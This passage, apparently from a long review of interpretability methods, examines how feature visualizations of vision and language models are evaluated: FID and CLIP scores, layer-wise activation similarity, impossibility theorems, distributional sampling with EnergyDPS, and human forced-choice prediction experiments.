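For another transformer, ViT-L-16, CLIP recognized 68.2% of VITAL's images and 64.8% of the photographs. A typical-looking image can be easier to label than a cluttered photograph, so a high score shows that the image depicts the class well, but not that it depicts what the network uses.

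If a network has learned to recognize terriers by the sofas they sit on, a faithful image for "terrier" would show a sofa. CLIP would presumably label that image a sofa, so the check would score it below a neat picture of a terrier, even though the sofa reveals the network's fault. The check also needs a class name to compare with CLIP's label, and most inner units don't have one.

CLIP is independent of ResNet50, but VITAL's images contain information from real photographs of the class. When VITAL used only five reference photographs per class, CLIP still recognized 57.6% of the resulting images. MACO uses only the average spectrum of photographs, so some of VITAL's advantage over it must come from the reference photographs. It is hard to say how much without a test that gives both methods the same photographs.

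### Realism and FID

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, measures how closely a set of synthesized images resembles a set of photographs. The researcher runs both sets through a network and records the vector of activations in a late layer for each image. The next step is to summarize each set by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary together. Then

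FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Zero means that the two summaries are identical. With a single activation, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the photographs have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the synthesized images have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, the FID is 2.25. The average is right, and the whole distance comes from a lack of variety.

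FID compares sets of images, so it can't identify a single bad one. Fel and colleagues therefore added a plausibility score, which measures how far each visualization is from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. MACO did better than the Fourier method on both measures, though its FID was only slightly lower, at 230.7 against 250.3 on FlexiViT and 312.7 against 318.2 on ResNet50V2.

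Removing MACO's random crops and noise raises the activation, but it also worsened the FID, a measure of realism, from 211 to 324.5. Researchers may therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same images, depending on whether they rank methods by activation or by realism.

The network that supplies the activations matters a great deal. The name comes from the Inception network, and Fel and colleagues used Inception v3. Görgün and colleagues write that they used ResNet50's second-to-last layer for every network they studied, but the main table in their paper gives scores based on each studied network's own activations. The supplement by Görgün and colleagues settles the matter by printing both:

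| Network studied | ResNet50 activations: VITAL / MACO | Studied network's own activations: VITAL / MACO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 58.8 / 360.7 | 58.8 / 360.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 88.6 / 369.6 | 3.9 / 62.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.4 / 418.6 | 0.27 / 1.80 |
| ViT-L-16 | 128.0 / 371.5 | 126.3 / 947.0 |
| ViT-L-32 | 174.3 / 280.8 | 147.3 / 2,318.9 |

VITAL beats MACO in both columns, but by very different margins. Görgün and colleagues describe its scores as more than ten times better than those of other methods. With the networks' own activations, that is true against MACO for ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32. With ResNet50's activations, MACO's FID is only 1.6 to 6.1 times as high as VITAL's. For DenseNet121, DeepInversion beats VITAL with the network's own activations (0.20 against 0.27) but loses with ResNet50's (93.3 against 79.4). The scores in the right-hand column can't be compared between rows, because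 each network's activations have their own scale.

### Methods that resemble their tests

VITAL changes an image until its activations in several layers match those of real photographs of the class. FID measures a similar match using activations in a late layer, so a good score shows that the optimization worked but is weak evidence that the image explains the network. Görgün and colleagues concede that FID is "aligned with our objective".

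A method can score well on these measures without showing what the network relies on. For example, one method synthesizes nothing and picks, for each class, a random photograph that the network labels correctly. Its accuracy is therefore 100%, its FID should be close to zero, and CLIP recognizes about 69% of its images, slightly more than for VITAL. But a photograph of a terrier on a sofa doesn't show whether the network used the terrier or the sofa to label it.

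Fel and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2023. They left methods with learned generators out of their comparison because a generator trained on photographs would inevitably get a better FID. VITAL has no such generator, but its use of reference images raises the same difficulty. IntActEval is biased the other way, towards methods that only raise the activation.

The best number of reference photographs for VITAL depends on the measure. With five photographs per class instead of 50, its FID on ResNet50 improved from 58.8 to 40.3, but the share of images that CLIP recognized fell from 66.6% to 57.6%. This may be because averaging over fewer photographs preserves more of their variety, which improves FID, but makes the images less typical of their class.

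### Ratings from 58 people

Because of these limits, Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 volunteers to judge the images. In one part, the volunteers saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it. In another, they rated how well images for an inner unit matched photographs that strongly activated it. In a third, they described an unlabeled image in a word or short phrase, and a language model was used to measure how close each description was to the true class name.

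VITAL did best in all three parts. On the description task, its median similarity to the true name was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. At the 5th percentile, its images still scored close to 0.5, against about 0.25 for the others. This is decent evidence that people can tell what VITAL's images depict.

High ratings don't show that volunteers can tell what a unit will do. Someone who sees the word "terrier" and gives an image 5 out of 5 has judged that it looks like a terrier, without having to predict whether the network would respond more to a terrier's face or to its fur. A random photograph of a terrier would probably also get a 5. The ratings for inner units have a further problem, because VITAL builds its images from patches that strongly activate the unit, and the volunteers compared those images with photographs that also strongly activate it. The description task is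 fairer because it doesn't give away the answer, but volunteers still name a class rather than predict the response to a new input.

In a separate test, Görgün and colleagues asked 42 people which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a unit more. Other researchers had developed this kind of prediction test. For class outputs, people who saw images from VITAL or DeepInversion were right 100% of the time, compared with 92.9% for MACO and 90.5% for the Fourier recipe. For inner units, the figures were 95.2% for VITAL, 88.9% for MACO and 87.3% for the Fourier recipe.

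The percentages make the gaps between methods look larger than they are. The test rotated four methods across four class outputs, so each method apparently got 42 answers. MACO's 92.9% would then be 39 correct answers, against VITAL's 42. For inner units the difference is about eight answers out of 126. Apparently no group answered without seeing a visualization, so the test can't show how much of the roughly 90% accuracy came from the visualizations and how much from common sense about which part of a photograph matters.

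### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a check that compares activations in the layers between the pixels and the unit. If a visualization explains how the network processes photographs of dogs, it should produce activations in these layers similar to those the photographs produce. The idea came from their network with the feather unit and the donut image, in which photographs and synthesized images reached the same unit through different paths in the network.

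For each layer, the researcher calculates three average similarities:

- between two photographs of the same class, such as two dogs;
- between photographs of different classes, such as a dog and a pizza;
- between a photograph of a class and a visualization of that class.

Geirhos and colleagues measured similarity with Spearman's correlation. It replaces the activations in each image's vector with their ranks and then correlates the ranks, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The raw numbers are hard to interpret alone, since any two photographs have some similarity. The researcher therefore rescales them:

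score = (visualization − different class) / (same class − different class)

Suppose in some layer two dog photographs have a similarity of 0.50, a dog photograph and a pizza photograph 0.20, and a dog photograph and a dog visualization 0.26. The score is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.2. This means the visualization's similarity to a dog photograph is a fifth of the way from that of an unrelated photograph to that of another dog photograph.

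Rescaling becomes unstable when the two photograph similarities are almost equal. If they are 0.205 and 0.200, a visualization with a similarity of 0.210 would score 2. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the two similarities differed by less than 0.01.

The researchers applied the check to Inception-V1 and to images from the standard *Feature Visualization* recipe. They used class outputs, such as "dog", because the correct responses of these outputs are known, unlike the meaning of inner units. They estimated that comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would take about 1,800 years, so they took ten random classes, made ten visualizations of each, and compared a sample of the pairs.

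The score stayed close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a visualization of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as to photographs of anything else. The score rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because gradient ascent maximizes an output at the end of the network, and the images can produce similar late activations through different earlier ones. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same overall result.

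Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a visualization can have strange colours and edges and still show the right object. The failure in the middle layers is more serious. Those layers contain InceptionV1's units for eyes, snouts and fur, and a visualization meant to explain "dog" should activate them much as a photo of a dog does.

A reviewer suggested that the images might fail because they are unlike the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a set of photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than a visualization was to photographs of its class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though visualizations may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

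Another objection is that the correlation covers everything in the image. Photographs of dogs often share backgrounds such as lawns and sofas, which a visualization of only dogs' faces would lack. This could lower the score of a good explanation. But it seems unlikely to reduce the score to zero in layers that detect fur and eyes.

### What a pass would mean

Geirhos and colleagues call the check a "necessary, but not a sufficient" condition for trusting a method. A score near zero is evidence that the image reaches its target by an unusual route. A high score shows only that the activations are similar, which can happen even when the image has the wrong contents.

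Their example is a dataset in which every cow stands on grass. A unit responds to the grass and ignores the cows, but its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. The image would pass the check because it would produce much the same activations as the photographs, but someone who looked at it would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. The random photograph of a terrier would pass for the same reason.

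The published failure is also limited to class outputs, one network from 2014 and one recipe from 2017. It doesn't show that MACO or VITAL fails, or that the same recipe fails on a vision transformer. To check the dog-face unit, a researcher would have to replace the class photographs with something else, such as the images that activate the unit most, which may have little in common if the unit is polysemantic. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on every new method, and using visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

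### Newer methods

At least one newer method has passed a version of the check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the target's activation and h gives the activations of a chosen hidden layer. Both images go through the same random crops and noise at every step. The second term keeps the new image's hidden activations close to those of the original photograph. The result is the same photograph with some parts exaggerated, so a knot might become more obviously a knot.

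With a suitable λ, these images were on average more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. In the example above, a similarity of 0.55 would give a rescaled score of about 1.17. The images probably scored higher because each photograph contains much that is unrelated to its class, while the ascent strengthens what photographs of the class have in common. When λ was zero, the images drifted towards ordinary feature visualizations.

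The image passes partly by construction, since it begins as a photograph and the penalty keeps its hidden activations close to that photograph's. Still, the result shows that an image can change visibly while the network processes it along the usual path, which wasn't obvious beforehand. The image can still mislead as an explanation, for example when the target has nothing to do with the photograph. *Feature Accentuation* reports that maximizing "school bus" on a picture of an iguana gave the iguana bus-like features, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original. The paper proposes covering the result with an attribution mask, so that only the regions that mattered in the original photograph show.

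Görgün and colleagues ran a related but weaker test on VITAL, plotting activations from ResNet50's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. VITAL's images landed in the middle of the right clusters of photographs, while images from the Fourier-based methods all landed at a single point far from every cluster. But this is a late layer, where even the standard recipe's score had begun to rise in InceptionV1, and the plot reduces the activations to two dimensions. They don't report the layer-by-layer check, and there seems to be no published result for MACO either. The plausibility score that Fel and colleagues used comes closest. It also compares hidden activations with those of photographs, but it has no different-class baseline to show how good a score is.

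VITAL would have an advantage in the layer-by-layer check because it matches activations directly, but it could still fail. Its loss ignores where in the image the activations occur, whereas the correlation compares them position by position. Suppose a channel has activations (0, 9, 1, 2) on a photograph and (9, 0, 2, 1) on the synthesized image. The sorted lists are identical, so VITAL's loss for the channel is zero, but the ranks are reversed, so Spearman's correlation is −1. Over a whole layer, matching activations should still help, because channels that are strong on the photographs will also be strong on the synthesized image.

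An informative test of VITAL would therefore use layers that the optimization did not match and photographs that were not among its references. It would also include a real photograph of a different class with the same background, such as a cat on the terrier's sofa, to measure how much of the similarity comes from the background.

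## What the strongest response leaves unknown

Suppose a feature visualization passes every check so far and is the image that activates the unit most. Someone who has this image and the image that activates the unit least knows the unit's response to two images. How much they can infer about its response to all other images depends on what else they know about the unit.

A unit with a single input x between 0 and 1 might compute f(x) = x or g(x) = x⁵⁰. Both functions have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1, so a perfect visualization would look the same for both. But at x = 0.9, f gives 0.9 and g gives about 0.005, and g doesn't reach 0.5 until x is about 0.986. A dog-face unit like f would respond to anything fairly dog-like, while one like g would respond only to a nearly perfect dog's face.

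### Two impossibility theorems

Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. They treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit as a function f from images to activations between 0 and 1. Their setup is generous to feature visualization, because the user gets the exact extremes and the activation at each:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

In practice, gradient ascent finds only approximate peaks. The user then applies some rule D to these four items to guess the unit's response to every image. The rule can be anything, including a person's judgement. Its error, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞, is the largest difference between the guess and the true activation across all images.

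A user can always guess the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the first theorem, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every unit f in a given class, the class also contains a unit f′ with the same extremes, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The proof needs only two functions. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. The other rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. They have the same extremes, but at x = 0.5 one gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any guess at the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A small ReLU network can compute either function exactly, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help.

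The second theorem covers an easier task, which is to say whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let m be the midpoint, and let 1[·] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then for every rule and every unit there is again a unit f′ in the class with the same extremes and

‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖∞ ≥ 1[f_max ≠ f_min]

Unless the unit is constant, the right-hand side is 1, so the rule puts at least one image on the wrong side of the midpoint.

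Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of function classes, with stronger assumptions further down the table:

| What the user knows about the unit | Exact prediction? | Prediction within a chosen error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black box) | No | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that minimizes its average loss on some data | No | No | No |
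| Its activation changes at a rate of at most L, and L is known | No | No | Only for small L |
| It is made of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

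Monotonicity doesn't help because it fixes only the direction of change. Both functions in the proof rise from 0 to 1 without falling. Convexity prevents a function from rising above the straight line between its minimum and its maximum, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that the error can still be at least a quarter of the range. The error is larger in the opening example. Both x and x⁵⁰ are convex, and near x = 0.92 they differ by about 0.90, so any guess is wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them.

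It is more surprising that the extremes don't determine a weighted sum. Take an image with two pixels and these two units:

A = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1
B = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Units A and B both reach 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and 0 when the colours are swapped. If both pixels are white, A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.1. The best image, which is the same for both units, doesn't show that A depends mostly on the first pixel and B on the second. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty can help here. In the earlier toy unit, a mild penalty stopped the ascent at an image with shading and stripes in the same ratio as the unit's weights.

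A known limit on how fast the activation can change, called a Lipschitz constant L, helps if it is small. Suppose again that the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1. With L = 1, only the straight line fits. With L = 1.5, the activation at 0.9 must be at least 0.85, but at 0.5 it can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. With L = 2, both functions from the proof fit, and the activation at 0.5 can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In general, an image's activation is sure to be closer to the maximum than to the minimum if the image's distance from the best image is less than (f_max − f_min)/(2L). Adversarial examples suggest that this distance is probably tiny for ordinary image networks.

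### Snow, skis and dogs

The same problem arises when a unit responds to either of two things. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two scores, one for snow and one for dogs. Snow can score up to 10 and dogs up to 7, so the image that activates the unit most shows snow. An ascent from a different starting image may get stuck at an image of a dog that scores 7, but a researcher who keeps only the strongest result will discard it.

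Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a real unit much like this in ResNet-50. Channel 136 in the network's last stage responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. These concepts may be more related than they look, since sled dogs appear in snow. A neighbouring channel, 140, responds to birds at all activation levels, but to different kinds at different levels. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also reports that different activation ranges of a unit match different concepts.

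These lower activations affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng switched off ResNet-50's channels one at a time and measured the change in its accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of photographs accounted for 31%. The total adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it includes many that are tiny or cancel out, and some of the remaining effect may be of little interest. But the usual grid of nine or fifteen photographs covers a very small part of what a channel does.

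Generating several different images, as Olah and colleagues did, could show that the unit also responds to dogs. The researcher should then report how strongly each image activates the unit, because otherwise a viewer can't tell that snow activates it more strongly than dogs do.

### What the theorems don't rule out

The theorems show that no rule works for every function in a class, but this doesn't mean that trained units are usually unpredictable. A class such as "all neural networks" contains a vast number of functions that training on photographs would never produce. The error measure is also strict, because a rule fails if it is badly wrong on a single image. The two functions in the proof differ most halfway between the extremes. For images, that would be roughly a blend of the best and worst images, which might not look like a photograph.

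Geirhos and colleagues accept that their analysis covers the worst case, but they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. How often it does so is an open question, and they think answering it would require solving some large problems in learning theory. People who see feature visualizations predict units' responses better than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, and it means that the way people read the images suits many of the units tested. Nobody yet knows how to tell in advance whether a particular unit is one of them.

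The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. Starting from photographs that strongly activated a unit, they ran gradient ascent and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. For a perfectly linear unit, it wouldn't turn at all. People had found units with less turning easier to interpret (Spearman's correlation −0.36). This is weak support for the theory, because the correlation held mainly when only the first few steps were counted, and a second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02).

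Misleading units also don't have to arise by chance, since someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead.

### Top-activating images depend on the dataset

Real photographs have the same problem, because two functions can share their ten highest peaks and still differ everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues therefore expect their theorems to extend to top-activating images. Another limitation is that these images change with the dataset.

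In the best-known example, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each source alone would have supported a confident explanation of the neuron, but no two of these explanations agree.

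Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top-activating sentences for random directions. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron or direction is special.

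Their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the vector space, so a different group of neighbouring sentences lies furthest along a given direction in each one.

The "neurons" in this study are entries of the vector that BERT's last layer outputs. The 2026 findings are about MLP neurons, so this study's results don't contradict them.

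Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every explanation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead used The Pile, a mixed collection, and reports that the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of its component datasets. This variety makes a consistent pattern more convincing, though a neuron whose maximum activation occurs only in one kind of text could still mislead.

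A search for the nine images that most activate a unit always returns nine, even if the dataset contains nothing the unit was trained to detect. In street scenes without animals, the top nine for the dog-face unit might all show fur collars. These would activate the unit less than dogs would, so the researcher should record the activations.

Even when a feature's activating examples share a clear pattern, new examples of that pattern may not activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identified eight language-model features that scored above 0.9 for interpretability but did not activate on any of the new passages a language model wrote to resemble their activating examples. The way the new passages began may explain three of these failures. The other five suggest that a pattern can be far too broad even when it fits every example a researcher has seen.

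### A distribution instead of a maximum

The image that produces the strongest response isn't necessarily the clearest either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, the run with the highest activation did not produce the most recognizable face. The paper recommends choosing among runs by eye, but this favors clear images, which carries the risks described earlier.

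Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the single best image with a whole distribution. Let p(x) be the frequency of image x among natural images and s(x) its activation. They look for a new distribution q that has an average activation of at least m and is otherwise as close to p as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

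KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

which is zero when q equals p and grows as q favors images that are rare under p.

To solve this, add a multiplier β for the condition on the average activation and a multiplier λ for the condition that the frequencies sum to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(x) must be zero:

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) + λ = 0

Solving for q(x) gives p(x)exp(βs(x)) times a constant, and since the frequencies must sum to 1,

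q(x) = p(x)exp(βs(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x)exp(βs(x))

q weights each image by its natural frequency times a factor that grows with its activation. A larger β gives a higher average activation, so m determines β. If m is no higher than the natural average, β is zero and q equals p.

For example, suppose there are three types of image with frequencies 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the unit's activations on them are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 2, the factors are 1, about 7.4 and about 54.6. Multiplying each frequency by its factor gives 0.90, 0.67 and 0.55, and dividing these by their sum gives shares of about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26.

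The usual alternative is a hard threshold, which keeps every image above some activation and discards the rest. If it keeps everything above 0, the shares are 0, 0.90 and 0.10, and the average activation is 1.1. The soft weighting reaches the same average with β ≈ 2.4 and shares of 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39:

| | Activation 0 | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | KL from natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
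| Natural images | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hard threshold | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Soft weighting, same average | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.51 |

Most of what the threshold keeps barely passes it. Raising the threshold above 1 would leave only the third type, so a small change in the setting can replace nearly all the evidence. The soft weighting changes gradually. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Zhou and colleagues raised the target average by 0.08 and measured how much of each distribution moved. At the highest target they tested, 3.5% of the distribution moved with the threshold and 1.9% with the soft weighting.

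But the table shows that, because of the soft weighting, 29% of the images meant to explain the unit don't activate it at all. Preferring images close to natural ones is a choice about what makes a good explanation, and the mathematics can't justify it.

Ordinary feature visualization is the extreme case of large β, where the distribution shrinks onto the images with the highest activation. With a penalty R, gradient ascent climbs toward the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), where λ is now the penalty's weight and the penalty stands in for p. Zhou and colleagues point out that the peak of a distribution with many dimensions can be nothing like a typical sample. For example, if every pixel varies independently around grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but almost every sample is noisy.

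The theorems also do not apply to the full distribution q. Someone who knew p, q and β could in principle use log(q(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) − log Z to recover the activation s(x) of every natural image x, up to a constant. But people usually see about four samples from q, not the full distribution.

### Results on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step. At every step, their sampler, EnergyDPS, estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the gradient of the unit's activation on that estimate, and shifts the image slightly in that direction. This requires no extra training, but it is approximate, because exact sampling would require a different correction at each noise level, which nobody can compute directly. The sampler also stops making these shifts once the activation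 passes a cap, so it doesn't quite follow the formula.

They tested it on a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, using 100 features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of a diffusion model to raise the activation, and tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then looked at four images per feature, without knowing the method, and rated how clearly the images shared a concept:

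| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Image quality: QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Image quality: NRQM | 4.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Clarity, average of four people (1–4) | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 (1–4) | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini-3-flash-lite (1–4) | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Seconds per image | 48 | 217 | 96 |

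The human averages here come from the four individual scores in the paper's appendix. The paper's main table gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages of only the first three raters. All four raters scored EnergyDPS highest, but by different margins. One gave it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02.

The raters also described EnergyDPS's images more consistently, but they could agree on a description and still be wrong about the feature. No one had to predict the feature's response to a new image, and the blinded study didn't include top-activating photographs for comparison. The results therefore show that EnergyDPS's images are clearer than MACO's at a similar activation, which is useful, but they don't show that the images explain more.

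In a separate pilot, GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 neurons and 100 features, giving the features an average of 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. This is some evidence that features are still worth learning in image models, despite the recent results for neurons in language models, but it comes from one AI judge and one kind of visualization.

### What the diffusion model adds

If two images activate the unit equally, the factor exp(βs(x)) is the same for both, so their relative frequency in q is the same as in p, which comes from the diffusion model. Features that don't affect the unit's activation therefore appear about as often as they do in natural images with the same activation. For example, a generator can add a whole dog to the picture of a unit that responds only to fur.

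Zhou and colleagues also steered the images towards a text prompt describing a great white shark. As the images came to match the prompt, their content changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. So we can infer very little from a high activation about which parts of an image the feature needs.

The samples also depend on the dataset, just as top-activating photographs do. Suppose the three image types in the earlier example had frequencies of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. With the same unit and β = 2, the shares would be about 0.11, 0.78 and 0.12, and the unit would seem to be mainly about the second type.

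Zhou and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing their ImageNet-trained diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the NRQM score hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74). They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But the faces-only version still scored better than MACO on both measures, although most of the features presumably have nothing to do with faces. This suggests that the quality scores mostly reflect how well the diffusion model generates images.

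The researchers acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. But their samples move away from ordinary images as the nudging gets stronger, so the prior doesn't completely determine the result.

In one of their examples, samples with low activation for a feature showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, usually without a clear ball. At high activation, every sample contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. A single best image would have shown the ball but not the court. But the diffusion model has learned that courts and balls appear together, so the samples don't prove that the feature responds to courts. Testing the feature on real photographs of empty courts, and of tennis balls in other places, would help settle this.

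## Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

A person who understands what the dog-face unit responds to should be able to tell which of two new photographs activates it more. The unit's measured activations determine the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether an image looks meaningful. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) built an experiment around this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and later researchers have mostly adapted their design.

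### Running a forced-choice test

In each trial, the participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the other. Two query images appear in the middle, both photographs that are not among the references. One activates the unit strongly and the other very weakly or negatively, and the participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly. The choice is forced, with no "don't know" button, so guessing scores 50%. Participants also rate their confidence from 1 to 3.

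A researcher who tests only units with clear pictures learns little about the rest of the network. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 channels of InceptionV1 at random, four from each of nine blocks of layers, and added nine that looked easy to interpret. In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, because late layers of convolutional networks have more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. They calculated in advance that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks would take about 86 units per network and 30 answers per unit. They settled on 84 units because 63 people with 40 trials each give 2,520 answers, exactly 30 per unit.

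The reference images are the explanation under test, so they can be synthesized images, top-activating photographs or both. The query images come from the two ends of the unit's activation range, which makes the task as easy as possible. Borowski and colleagues split the most extreme photographs into batches and gave different participants different batches, so that one odd photograph would not decide the result for a unit.

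Participants learn the task through practice trials, and are told after each one whether they were right. Catch trials show who has stopped paying attention, because their answer is obvious. For example, one query image may be a copy of a reference image. In the first laboratory experiment, participants missed only 2 of 180 catch trials. Online experiments need stricter rules for excluding participants, and researchers should set these rules before collecting data. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed more than one of five catch trials, spent under 15 seconds on the instructions, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. They collected 133,310 answers and kept 76,000.

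Some trials, or a separate group of participants, should have no reference images. Accuracy without them shows how well people can do from the query images alone. In the first experiment it was close to 50%, as expected when people see two unrelated photographs and know nothing about the unit.

### Photographs and synthesized images

Borowski and colleagues compared top-activating photographs with images from the *Feature Visualization* recipe. They had meant the photographs to be a simple baseline, but people did better with them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated the comparison online with some of the same channels:

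| Experiment | People | Reference images | Correct with synthesized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 23 | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 23 | One strong | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 260 | Nine strong, nine weak | 65% | 84% |

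Synthesized images help, since every score in the table is above 50%. But in the first experiment, people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, and took 3.7 seconds longer to reach a correct answer. The scores for photographs also fell less between experiments.

Expertise made no significant difference. The second experiment included ten people who knew convolutional networks and 13 who didn't, and both groups did better with photographs. The nine channels that looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than the randomly chosen ones, so published examples may be more representative than critics feared, at least by this measure.

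Photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that researchers usually want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a good answer for someone choosing which explanation to show, but people could still be succeeding by matching whole scenes, for example by picking the query image with a lawn because the dogs in the reference images are all on lawns.

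The synthesized reference images almost always activated the units about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the ascent early to match the photographs' activation, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognizable content.

The averages hide some large differences between channels. For one channel in a middle layer, only four of ten people were right with synthesized images, while nine were right with photographs. For a channel in the last block, the pattern was reversed. Ten answers per channel is very few, but the contrast suggests that researchers trying to understand a particular unit should look at both kinds of image. Borowski and colleagues also admit that they were often surprised when participants picked the right image, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

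### Covering part of a photograph

The usual argument for synthesis is that it separates what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. A test with whole photographs can't check this well, so in 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues designed a better one with partly covered photographs. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a plain square whose sides were 40% as long as the image's. They tried every position and kept two copies, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. For the dog-face unit, one copy might hide the dog's head and the other might hide part of the sofa.

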